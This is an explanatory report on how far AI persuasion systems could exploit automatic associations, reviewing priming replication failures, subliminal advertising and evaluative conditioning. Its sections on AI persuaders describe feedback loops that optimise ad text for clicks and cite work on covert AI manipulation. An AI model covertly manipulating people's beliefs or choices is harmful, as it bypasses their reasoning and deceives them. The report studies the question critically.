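# How far AI persuasion systems can exploit automatic associations

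## What is an automatic association, and what would it take to exploit one?

An automatic association is a link in memory through which one thing brings another to mind, or affects how a person feels about it, without the person intending it. Advertisers have long tried to exploit such links, for example by showing a car on a mountain road or a soft drink among laughing friends. AI systems can now write, draw and hold conversations on a scale no agency could match, and they can learn from how people react. How much such a system could gain from automatic responses depends partly on the technology but mostly on human psychology, and some of the relevant psychological research has a poor record.

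In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman puts the words "bananas" and "vomit" side by side and describes what happens to the reader in the next second or two. Unpleasant images and memories come up, the reader's face twists slightly in disgust, and their heart speeds up. Nothing connects the two words, but the mind supplies a sketchy story in which the bananas caused the sickness, and for a short while bananas appeal less. Words related to "vomit", such as "stink" and "nausea", become easier to recognize, as do words related to "bananas", such as "yellow" and "fruit". Good Medicine's *Our minds work associatively* (2012) reproduces the passage at length.

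This is a demonstration, not an experiment. Kahneman did not measure anyone's pulse, so readers can only compare his description with their own reaction. Decades of laboratory work support the claim about easier recognition, but Kahneman gives no measurement of the aversion to bananas in this passage, and he adds that it will pass.

### How one idea brings up another

The usual explanation for the easier recognition is spreading activation, which Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus set out in 1975. *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* (Foster, Wakefield and colleagues, 2016) describes the model as a network with a node for each concept and links that run both ways. The link between "raspberry" and "blackberry" is strong, the one between "raspberry" and "orange" is weaker, and "raspberry" and "automobile" are barely related. Frequent use strengthens a link. When someone reads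 "raspberry", that node becomes active and activation spreads to its neighbors, then to their neighbors, moving faster along stronger links. The more strongly the first node is activated, the further the activation spreads. It fades with time or when the person turns to something else.

Researchers test automatic associations by showing people a word, then a string of letters, and asking them to decide as fast as they can whether the string is a real word. People are quicker to accept "tiger" after "cat" than after "screwdriver". This effect is called semantic priming, and the first word is the prime. According to *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, the pattern holds across thousands of word pairs. The same project had language models list associations for each word, then checked the lists by simulating semantic priming in a network built from them. So a language model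 can produce its own map of common associations. To exploit them, a persuader would still need the activated ideas to affect what people think or do.

Even in semantic priming, some of the effect may not be automatic. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* describes competing explanations, some of which don't involve links between words. For example, "cat" and "tiger" share features, so reading one may complete some of the processing needed to read the other. People may also guess which word is coming, or check after seeing it whether the two words fit. Both can happen alongside the automatic spread of activation and make it hard to tell how much of the speed-up that spread produces.

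### What "automatic" means

Psychologists usually list four features of an automatic response. In the working definition from Wegner and Bargh's 1998 handbook chapter, the person does not intend the response, is not aware of it, has it before there is time to reflect, and finds it hard to stop even after noticing it. Psychologists call the third feature "efficient", meaning that the response takes little attention. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* reports that Bargh elsewhere called these features the "four horsemen of automaticity". Early theories tended to assume that the four features occur together.

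In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) reviewed the experiments and found that the features of automaticity often occur without each other. A skilled typist gives hardly any attention to each key, but chose to start typing and can stop at any time. Kahneman's reader sees both words and may notice the disgust too, but did not ask for it and cannot prevent it. In one experiment Moors describes, hungry people gave food words more attention than people who were not hungry did. Presumably none of them decided to, but the response still depended on what they wanted at that moment, so the same cue will affect some people more than others.

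Moors advises researchers to say which feature of automaticity they mean. *Automaticity revisited* does this, and covers only processes that start without intent and that nothing can stop or interfere with. A persuader would also care most about these features, because an advertisement that still works on someone who has seen through it is valuable. The person's awareness matters more to ethics and law than to persuasion.

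Popular accounts tend to omit Wegner and Bargh's caution that the classic experiments in social psychology typically disabled only one kind of control, and only briefly. Participants still followed instructions, made plans and restrained themselves in every other respect. Ordinary behavior mixes automatic and controlled elements, so an automatic response is only one influence on a choice, and the person can often overrule it. Dismissing automaticity altogether would also be a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* defends it while granting that the most famous priming studies have not held up.

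### Three ways for influence to go unnoticed

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. The person could be unaware of three different things, and the definition doesn't specify which.

An unnoticed, or subliminal, stimulus is one the person does not perceive at all, such as a single frame spliced into a film. In the laboratory, researchers show a picture and cover it about 20 milliseconds later with another, which keeps the first from reaching consciousness. The online textbook entry *subliminal perception* accepts that people can judge such a picture pleasant or unpleasant, but it classes the famous 1950s "Drink Coca-Cola" experiment as fictitious. Moors's review suggests that a subliminal cue must be strong enough to affect a person unconsciously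 but too weak to pass the higher threshold for consciousness. If activation from a weak stimulus spreads less far, then hiding a cue probably weakens its effect.

An unnoticed influence is different: the person perceives the cue but not its effect. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers in 1977 to judge four pairs of nylon stockings in a row on a table, a study that W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* uses to show how little people know about their own reasons. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had anything to do with it. Everyone could see where the stockings lay. (A denial like this is imperfect evidence, since people may simply give the reason that sounds sensible.)

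When the intent is unnoticed, the person does not know that anyone is trying to persuade them. For example, a friend might praise a phone without mentioning that they earn a commission on it. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) allows for this case by distinguishing manipulators who hide the stimulus from those who leave it in plain view but hide their own role or aims. This need not involve an automatic association. The friend's arguments may be good, and the listener may weigh them carefully, but without the skepticism they would apply to a salesman.

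Moors's analysis helps to distinguish these. Being conscious of a mental process means being conscious of what goes in, what comes out, and the step between. A subliminal frame removes awareness of what goes in, while the shoppers were unaware of the step. The friend's commission is a fact about the friend, not part of the listener's mental process. Writers on manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, often fail to separate the three. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, lists both obscured intentions and the use of emotional and cognitive weaknesses as ways manipulation escapes scrutiny, though a chatbot could easily do one without the other.

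### The AI persuader as a loop

An AI persuader is an AI system that produces messages, images or conversation meant to change what people believe or do. Such a system is easiest to understand as a loop. A generator makes variants, feedback measures how people respond to them, and selection keeps the best or adjusts the generator to make more like them.

The simplest loop is the A/B test, which marketers ran long before language models. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025), which sets out to automate the test, describes its basic form: marketers write two versions in advance, show each to a random share of users, count the clicks, and adopt the winner. Newer systems feed the count back into the model that writes the text. The system in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025)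 aims to maximize the click-through rate of the machine's text minus that of a text a person wrote for the same item. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the page with the ad was viewed. Meta has put a loop of this kind into a product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a large A/B test, a model trained on real ad performance raised advertisers' click-through rates.

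*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* estimates that advertisers who had the new model also created about three more text variants each, which gives the selection step more to choose from.

The feedback can come from a simulated listener instead of a person. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader in conversation with a simulated listener, and probed the listener's belief during the conversation instead of waiting for the outcome. The trained persuader also did better against listener models it had not encountered before. Simulated listeners make practice easier, but these results don't show how the persuader would do with people.

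Click counts don't show why people clicked. The winning text may mention a discount, explain the product better, or sit beside a prettier picture. Better click-through rates therefore show that the loop works, but not whether automatic associations played a part. Because the loop selects text by click count, it could also end up exploiting an association that nobody had thought of. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* argues that this can still count as intentional manipulation if the people in charge aim at the outcome and neglect how hidden the means are.

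### Three tests for an exploitable response

An AI persuader can exploit an automatic association only if independent teams can reproduce the response. Someone must also be able to trigger it on purpose in ordinary conditions, such as on a phone in a noisy room, and not only in a laboratory. And it must change a belief or choice that matters, such as a vote, a purchase or a medical decision.

Few effects pass all three tests easily. Semantic priming is real and easy to trigger, but it only changes how quickly people recognize a word, by a fraction of a second. Behavioral priming, the claim that an incidental cue changes later conduct, seemed to have consequences that matter, but *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect vanished when independent teams repeated the experiments.

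### How to read the numbers

Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary. If 50 of 100 voters favor a proposal and every voter's opinion shifts 0.1 SD toward "yes" (d = 0.1), about 4 more will favor it, assuming opinions follow a bell curve. If only 5 of the 100 favored it to begin with, the same shift would add about 1 supporter, because fewer voters are close to switching from "no" to "yes".

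The conversion works only when the experiment measures the choice itself, so a large d for reaction times is not evidence of an effect on votes. Small effects are also hard to detect. An experimenter needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.1 SD.

Publication bias is the distortion that results when journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Suppose a cue does nothing, and 100 teams each test it on two groups of 20 people. By the usual statistical standard, about five teams will find a "significant" difference by luck, two or three of them in the predicted direction. In groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to count as significant. If only the lucky teams publish, readers will see a large effect where there is none. Averaging the published studies does not remove the bias, and Mac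 Giolla and colleagues warn that no statistical correction for it is perfect.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data. Without it, a researcher can try several outcomes, drop participants whose data don't fit, and present the result that remains as the original prediction. Mac Giolla and colleagues preregistered their search strategy and main analyses, and disclosed that they had not preregistered their meta-analysis, the pooled average across studies.

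A close replication repeats the original method as exactly as possible. A conceptual replication makes a meaningful change to the method to see whether the idea extends further, so a failure is easy to blame on the change. Some defenders of priming say close replications can also mislead, because priming effects are so sensitive to context that some unknown condition may have differed. Mac Giolla and colleagues side with the psychologist Daniel Simons, who doubts the value of a finding that only its discoverers can produce, under conditions they cannot specify. Such a finding would be even less useful to a persuader, who has to produce the effect in strangers. A feedback loop might find the missing conditions by trial and error, but only if the effect is real.

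## Which claims about unconscious influence have failed?

Repeated tests have given little support to behavioral priming, the idea that a few well-chosen words on a page can make readers more generous or more hostile without any argument. Many psychologists believed in it for about fifteen years before other researchers ran these tests. If it worked, it would be the most useful automatic response for an AI persuader to exploit.

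### The elderly-priming experiment

The best-known evidence came from Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*. They started from William James's idea that merely thinking about a movement makes a person slightly more likely to make it. They reasoned that a stereotype should work the same way. Words about old age would make readers think of old people and therefore of slowness, which would make the readers themselves walk more slowly.

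Thirty New York University students, each working alone, took what they thought was a language test. They had to make a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five scrambled words. For half the students, the sets included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle", "retired" and "forgetful". The other half got neutral words, such as "thirsty" and "clean". The researchers left out words about speed so that a student who slowed down could not just be responding to the word "slow". Afterward, the experimenter directed each student to the elevator. Another member of the team, who sat in the corridor pretending to wait for a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk over 9.75 meters.

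Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same result, 8.20 seconds against 7.23. *Elderly Priming*, a post on the Replicability-Index blog, puts these differences at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations (d), which are very large effects for a word puzzle. The students also seemed unaware that the words had affected them. When the researchers gave the puzzle to 19 others and questioned them closely, only one saw any connection with old age, and that student could not guess how it might have affected anyone's behavior.

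Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students. A person using a stopwatch can make errors that favor the expected result, so they timed the students with two infrared sensors hidden in the corridor, the same distance apart as in the original. They also recruited experimenters who had never heard of the 1996 study. This time the old-age words made no difference. Students who had read them took 6.27 seconds, and the others took 6.39.

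Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could restore the effect. They recruited ten new experimenters and spent an hour persuading half of them that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an actor who behaved as the experimenter had been led to expect. The experimenters knew which version of the puzzle each of the 50 real participants had, and they timed the walk with a stopwatch while the sensors also timed it.

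| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The old-age words slowed students again, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Experimenters who expected the words to speed people up recorded faster walking on their stopwatches, but the sensors showed no such change. The sensors also showed a larger effect. Whichever version of the puzzle they had done, students took about 0.7 seconds longer to walk the distance if their experimenter expected slowness, apparently because of something in the experimenter's manner.

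That experiment had only about a dozen students in each group, so it deserves some of the same suspicion as the original. Doyen and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that the 1996 paper reported no precautions to keep the experimenter who handed out the puzzle from knowing who got which version. According to the paper, the experimenter packed the puzzles in advance and picked packets at random, so expectations may not explain the original result. Still, the larger experiment with the sensors found no effect.

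Bargh replied in a blog post, which he later took down. *Elderly Priming* reviews his objections. He argued that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in all 30 sets, which could have cancelled the effect by making students notice the theme. But the 1996 paper lists 28 such words for its 30 sets. He also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had at least surveyed 80 people about what they associated with old age and adapted the word list, whereas Bargh's team never checked that their own participants made the link. Axel Cleeremans, one of the Brussels team, later said the group had run another replication designed around Bargh's criticisms, and that it failed too. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one further failed attempt, by Hal Pashler and colleagues in 2011.

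The effect had already looked weak in 1998, when Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones in two studies and found differences of only d = 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. They attributed this to an extra task in their procedure rather than presenting it as a failed replication, and went on to a different finding. Several later papers treated weak results similarly. *Elderly Priming* pools the 15 tests available by 2012 and, after correcting for publication bias, estimates an effect of d = 0.42, with a margin of error that just includes zero. If that were the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would detect it only about one time in five, and Bargh and colleagues would have had roughly a 4% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

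### Money priming and Kahneman's admission

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman moves from word associations to behavioral priming in one chapter. He calls the study in which people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age an instant classic, and he tells readers that they "have no choice but to accept" the main conclusions of such studies.

Some of his most striking examples came from experiments on money that Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published in 2006. Some participants unscrambled phrases about money, and others sat near a stack of Monopoly money or a screen saver of floating dollar bills. People reminded of money worked on a hard problem almost twice as long as other participants before asking for help. They also picked up fewer of the pencils that an experimenter dropped. When asked to set out two chairs for a conversation with a stranger, they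 placed them 118 centimeters apart, compared with 80 for the others.

Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, recalculated the statistics behind the chapter. Nine tests from the money experiments were all significant, and eight of the nine p-values lay between about 0.02 and 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the cue did nothing, and 0.05 is the usual cutoff.) This pattern is suspicious because a real effect in a large enough study usually produces p-values far below the cutoff. Schimmack and colleagues estimated the tests' typical power, which is the chance of finding an effect of a given size if it is real, at 58%. At that rate, nine tests would all succeed less than 1% of the time, so either some failures are missing or the researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked.

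The rest of the chapter looks much the same. Schimmack and colleagues found 31 tests in total, all significant, with a typical power of 57%. One study, especially relevant to political persuasion, reported that people in Arizona were more likely to support extra school funding if they voted inside a school, and that pictures of classrooms had a similar effect in an experiment. The p-values for these results are 0.036 and 0.05.

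Money priming has also held up poorly in new data. *At this point, even Tom Cruise is skeptical* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that Doug Rohrer, Hal Pashler and Christine Harris ran four large experiments and found no evidence for it. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) pooled 246 results and found an average effect of d = 0.31, but the preregistered results averaged about 0.01. The largest effects came from laboratory studies that used an unsubtle cue, having people handle money.

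*Show Me the Money* may report the most informative test. Eugene Caruso and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 4,649 participants. Most of their cues brought money to mind, but none consistently changed how people behaved or described themselves.

In 2012, Kahneman wrote to researchers in the field, describing himself as a "general believer" and warning them of a looming train wreck. In 2017, he commented on an analysis by Schimmack and colleagues, admitting that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He found this especially embarrassing because his first paper with Amos Tversky, published in 1971, had warned against that mistake. He had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed, but now saw their agreement as a bad sign, because small studies of a real effect should fail fairly often and nobody had reported the failures.

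Kahneman still believed that cues can prime actions, though with smaller and less dependable effects than his chapter had suggested. He reasoned that the component processes all exist: words activate related words, the brain processes some stimuli that people do not consciously see, and thinking of an action prepares the body for it. But these processes can all exist without producing behavioral priming, and the money experiments suggest that they don't produce it. The psychologist Jeff Bowers also replied to Kahneman that the effects of subliminal primes last only seconds, whereas the famous experiments needed an effect that lasted until the participant had finished a task and left the room.

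### Seventy repeats, and who ran them

A single failed replication could be due to chance or poor technique, so Mac Giolla and colleagues searched the whole field for close replications and found 70, covering 49 original findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and reported an average effect of d = 0.72. The replications averaged 434 participants. Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and 66 found a smaller effect than the original study had.

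All 12 successes came from the 18 replications whose teams included at least one author of the original study. The average effect in those 18 was d = 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52 replications. None of these replications succeeded, and their average effect was d = 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03. If none of the cues had any effect, chance would have produced about one success in 52 attempts, so finding none is unsurprising. Even an effect at the top of the confidence interval would change the answer of only about 1 person in 100 on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

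One explanation is that the original researchers are better at running these experiments. Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt it, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and the necessary skill would have to be very rare for all of them to lack it. A more plausible explanation is that people who repeat their own experiment want it to work and, without a preregistered plan, can make choices that favor that result. Only 1 of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. Dijksterhuis, whose own experiments made him a leading priming researcher, has raised the possibility that many findings fail to replicate because the original researchers left out results that did not fit.

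The review is limited because independent teams tested only 35 of the 49 findings and may have picked the ones they already found hard to believe. Some prime that nobody has tried to replicate could still work. But the famous cues were the promising candidates, so a persuader looking for such a prime would have no list to start from.

### A meta-analysis that points the other way

In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) analyzed a much larger body of work and reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled 862 results from 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37. They call priming "a real psychological phenomenon" and argue that publication bias cannot explain it away.

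Most of those studies date from before preregistration became common, so nearly everything depends on how well the statistics can correct for missing failures. Dai and colleagues tried several methods:

| Analysis | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Small-study correction, milder version (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Small-study correction, stricter version (PET) | 0.15 |
| Assuming severe bias against nonsignificant results | 0.27 |
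| Assuming severe bias in favor of the predicted result | 0.03 |
| Preregistered results only | 0.02 |

The small-study corrections rely on the fact that publication bias most inflates the effects reported in small studies. They fit a trend through the results to estimate the effect that an extremely large study would find. PET and PEESE differ in the shape of the trend, and here that choice alone makes one estimate half the size of the other.

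The two rows on severe bias rest on different assumptions about which results psychologists publish. For the estimate of 0.27, Dai and colleagues assumed that significant results get published whichever way they point. For the estimate of 0.03, they assumed that only significant results in the predicted direction do. They prefer the higher figure because their data include some negative effects, but that isn't a strong reason. A researcher who predicts that old-age words will slow people down has little incentive to publish a result in which the words speed people up. Also, almost a quarter of the effects in the data came from unpublished reports, where unwelcome results are more likely to appear.

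Dai and colleagues have better arguments. The unpublished results averaged d = 0.26, lower than the published average of 0.39 but well above zero. Another correction method, which better handles several results from the same study, leaves an average of 0.14 even when they assume extreme bias against nonsignificant results of either sign. A reader of this paper alone could reasonably conclude that a small effect exists.

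Ulrich Schimmack attacked Dai and colleagues' paper in *Priming: A Pathological Paradigm* (2026). His main complaint, a familiar one, is that averaging flawed studies doesn't remove the flaws. Phrases such as "Your reanalysis" suggest that a chatbot drafted part of his text, but Dai and colleagues' own tables support its main figures.

His strongest evidence is in the last row of the table. Only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis were preregistered. Their 13 results averaged d = 0.02, while the rest averaged 0.37. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 results are too few to settle anything. They add that most were replications, and that replicators also have choices to make and may find a failure easier to publish than a success. They are right that 13 results are too few, since the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24. But Mac Giolla and colleagues' 52 independent replications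 give a far more precise estimate, which is also close to zero.

Schimmack also objects that the results vary too much for the average to predict the effect of any particular prime. Dai and colleagues' estimates of that variation allow a rough calculation. If the true effects of different primes follow a bell curve around 0.37, their standard deviation is about 0.4, so the effect of a new prime could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to 1.2. Nearly one prime in five would push people in the wrong direction. This calculation assumes that the uncorrected average is accurate.

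The meta-analysis is also not mainly about unconscious influence. People could see the prime in 84% of the results, and only 38% of the results came from studies that questioned participants step by step about whether they had guessed the purpose. A visible picture of a person winning a race may make someone work harder because they notice it and take it as a hint. Few people would dispute that, but behavioral priming became famous for a different claim, that primes influence people without their awareness.

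### What if context decides?

Defenders of priming can still argue that the effect depends on context, so a cue that worked on American students in 1996 may not work on Belgian students in 2012.

Mac Giolla and colleagues have some sympathy for this argument, but point out that it requires all 52 independent replications to have run into some hidden condition that cancels the effect. That is even harder to believe because sampling error accounts for practically all of the variation among their results. If context switched priming on and off, a few of the teams should have happened on favorable conditions and found large effects while others found none, and the results would have varied more than sampling error can explain.

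Even if the defenders of priming are right, it is of little use to a persuader. According to Bargh, the effect can disappear when people notice the theme of the words, when something draws their attention to the behavior, or when their culture lacks the association. An advertiser or a chatbot controls none of these conditions for a stranger reading on a phone, so a prime that worked in a trial could fail in another city or a month later.

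Dai and colleagues looked for features that predict when priming works, but the differences they found are too small to separate the primes that work from the ones that don't. Pictures did somewhat better than words (0.43 against 0.34), and primes did better when the behavior was socially desirable than when it was neutral (0.45 against 0.33).

A more specific idea is that a prime works by activating a goal the person already has. The meta-analysis provides some support for this. Primes that pointed to a particular behavior seemed to backfire when people placed little value on the goal. This finding is fragile, however, because only eight of the 862 results involved goals of low value.

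Researchers have also tested goal priming outside the laboratory. In 2010 Esther Papies and Petra Hamstra reported that customers in a butcher's shop who were watching their weight ate fewer free snacks when the shop displayed a poster for a diet recipe. Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham reported in 2009 that employees at a university fundraising call center raised more money when their instructions included a photograph of a woman winning a race. One meta-analysis of such achievement primes, which Dai and colleagues summarize, found an average effect of d = 0.44 across 34 results but included no test for publication bias.

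These studies are closer to ordinary life than a walk down a corridor, and goal priming may be the version of the theory most likely to survive. But the cues were in plain view, and a diet poster is much like a reminder. The people who responded to it already wanted to eat less. An AI system could certainly send well-timed reminders, which might well help someone on a diet, but they would give it little power to make people want something new.

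### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for the audience to notice, and that sales had jumped. Within months, 41% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. Other researchers could not reproduce the result. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Vicary confessed after five years that the experiment was "a gimmick", but the confession got far less attention than the original announcement. Many people kept believing in the technique.

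Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, pooled experiments on whether hidden messages affect which product people choose. The average correlation between exposure and choice was r = 0.0585, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.12.

Trappey took an average correlation of r = 0.06 as proof that subliminal advertising doesn't work, and compared it with the effect of aspirin on heart attacks. The comparison weakens the argument, because aspirin's effect is statistically tiny and doctors still prescribed it to millions of people. If r = 0.06 were real, it would change about 5 choices in every 100 between two equally popular products, which would be valuable to a company with a hundred million customers. The better reason for doubt is that the figure comes from older experiments without preregistration,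 and publication bias could easily produce an average that small even if there were no effect.

The strongest modern evidence for subliminal advertising comes from a Dutch study, *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), by Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus. Students watched a screen for a simple counting or detection task while the words "Lipton Ice", the name of an iced tea, flashed up repeatedly for 23 milliseconds at a time. Other students were shown a meaningless string of similar letters. All the students then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. The hidden name made students more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. The researchers asked students how thirsty they were in one experiment, and made some of them thirsty with salty candy in the other.

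The thirst condition makes the result more believable than Vicary's, because thirsty people already wanted a drink and the flashed name only brought one option more readily to mind. In 2009 Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues similarly reported that the logo of a glucose tablet brand affected only tired people. A 2011 follow-up from the Dutch group found that the effect also depended on what people habitually drank.

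None of these findings is solid. The experiments were small and came before preregistration was common. The glucose study changed the product and the task, so it was not a close replication, and two researchers from the Lipton Ice study also worked on the 2011 follow-up. Behavioral priming had similar support before independent teams repeated its experiments exactly.

Even if the Lipton Ice effect is as reported, it would be hard to exploit. The advertiser has to reach people while they are thirsty, keep their eyes on one part of the screen, and offer them a choice almost immediately. An ordinary advertisement can reach the same people and also tell them the price. Hiding the cue does not seem to add enough influence to make up for these constraints. In Dai and colleagues' data, subliminal primes had an average effect of d = 0.41 and visible ones 0.36, a difference well within the range of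 chance.

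## Which automatic effects hold up, and how large are they?

Behavioral priming effects disappeared when independent teams repeated the experiments, but some simpler effects held up. People recognize a word faster after a related one, and they come to like things that appear next to pleasant things. Repetition also makes them like things more and believe claims more readily. An AI system could trigger any of these responses with ordinary text and pictures. How much more persuasive this would make it depends on how large the effects are, how long they last, and how far changes in people's ratings carry over to their choices.

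### Semantic priming

*Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise measurement of semantic priming. The journal accepted the design and analysis plan before the researchers collected data, so acceptance could not depend on the results. Researchers in 126 laboratories took part, and the main analysis covers 25,163 people across 19 languages.

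Each participant took the usual word-recognition test with about 800 strings of letters, half of them real words. The strings included 75 pairs of related words, such as "dog" then "cat", and 75 unrelated pairs, such as "bus" then "cat". People recognized the second word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one, with a margin of error of less than a millisecond. The effect appeared in all 19 languages and was among the smallest in English.

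Buchanan and colleagues also express the effect as 0.12 standard deviations, but this is not comparable with the d values for other effects, because they divided by the trial-to-trial variation in one person's reaction times rather than the variation between people.

Some word pairs sped up recognition much more than others. People recognized "Juliet" much faster after "Romeo", but were slower to recognize "save" after "rescue". To test whether such differences were stable, Buchanan and colleagues randomly split the data into halves and compared them. The agreement between halves was 0.56 for word pairs, where 1 would be perfect, and they estimate that about 557 participants per condition could raise it to 0.80. For people, the agreement was only 0.08, so someone who seemed highly susceptible in half of their trials was hardly more likely than anyone else to seem so in the other half. A persuader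 could therefore use this test to find strong word pairs, but not susceptible people.

The effect fades quickly. In an earlier English-language project that Buchanan and colleagues use for comparison, the boost to a word's most common associate fell from 0.21 to 0.16 standard deviations when the gap between the two words grew from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The effect was about half as large in experiments that put one unrelated word between the two.

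Part of the priming that remains after a second may not be automatic. Neely, O'Connor and Calabrese (2010), in *Fast trial pacing in a lexical decision task*, gave people 0.4 seconds between trials instead of 2.5, which left them less attention to spare. The shorter interval made no difference when the second word followed within 0.16 seconds, but it eliminated priming at a longer gap. Neely and colleagues concluded that the automatic activation had already decayed by then. *The Long and Short of Semantic Priming Effects in Lexical Decision* (1997) describes an exception in which longer-lasting effects can appear if the two words share many features of meaning and the task makes people think about meaning.

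Participants in the 19-language study could see every word. In a very small experiment in *The Nature of Abstract Orthographic Codes*, related words sped up recognition by 32 milliseconds when people could see them and had no detectable effect when masked. But a 2009 meta-analysis by Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues found that masked words did produce semantic priming on average. So people probably don't need to be aware of the first word for it to affect them, though hiding it makes the effect less dependable.

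None of this gives a persuader much, especially in running text, where the next few words bring their own associations to mind.

### Evaluative conditioning

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like a thing after it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. In a typical experiment, people see one unfamiliar logo several times beside pleasant pictures and another beside unpleasant ones, then say how much they like each. An advertisement that shows a soft drink among laughing friends is an everyday example.

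*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010), the standard meta-analysis, found an average effect of d = 0.52 across 214 studies, according to *Learning to Dislike Chocolate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017). That is a substantial effect, but opinions of a made-up logo are easy to shape because nobody has formed one yet.

A persuader usually has to change the image of something people already know. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) is a meta-analysis of attempts to do this, often with the aim of changing behavior as well. Across 505 results from 23,845 people, the average effect was g = 0.21 (Hedges's g is d with a slight correction for small samples). The results showed some signs of publication bias, but the studies varied too much for a firm conclusion. The meta-analysis calls the technique "minimally efficient".

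In some experiments the new preference was still there after days or weeks, and in one from the 1980s after two months. But the 2025 meta-analysis found smaller effects when researchers waited before measuring them, so ratings taken immediately will overstate how much of an advertisement's effect remains by the time someone reaches a shop.

### Do people have to notice the pairing?

People would have little chance to resist evaluative conditioning if it worked without their noticing which things had been paired. The most cited evidence that it does comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) found only 23 published studies using the task, with an average effect of g = 0.20. After a correction for publication bias, the average fell to 0.07 and was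 no longer distinguishable from zero.

Moran and colleagues then ran the task again with 1,478 students in 12 laboratories, including Olson's. Olson and Fazio suggested changes to improve the chances of success and approved the final plan.

Students playing the part of a guard watched words and pictures that changed every second and a half for about eleven minutes. They pressed a key whenever a particular Pokémon appeared. Two other Pokémon, which they had no reason to watch for, appeared 20 times each, one always with something pleasant, such as the word "terrific", and the other always with something unpleasant. The students then filled in two questionnaires and chose quickly between pairs of pictures. The researchers asked what they had noticed only after these tasks.

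The result depends on who counts as having noticed the pairings. Moran and colleagues set four definitions in advance. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data and added a fifth, which excludes anyone who met any of the first four.

| Who counted as aware | Share of participants | Effect among the rest (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly in answer to open questions (the original definition) | 8% | 0.12 |
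| Mentioned any systematic pairing | 31% | 0.05 |
| Agreed, when told about such pairings, that they had seen them | 48% | 0.03 |
| Also picked the right Pokémon with some confidence | 27% | 0.05 |
| Met any of the four definitions above | 54% | 0.00 |

Only the effect in the first row is statistically significant. If 0.12 is the true size, Olson and Fazio's original experiment had about a 13% chance of detecting it.

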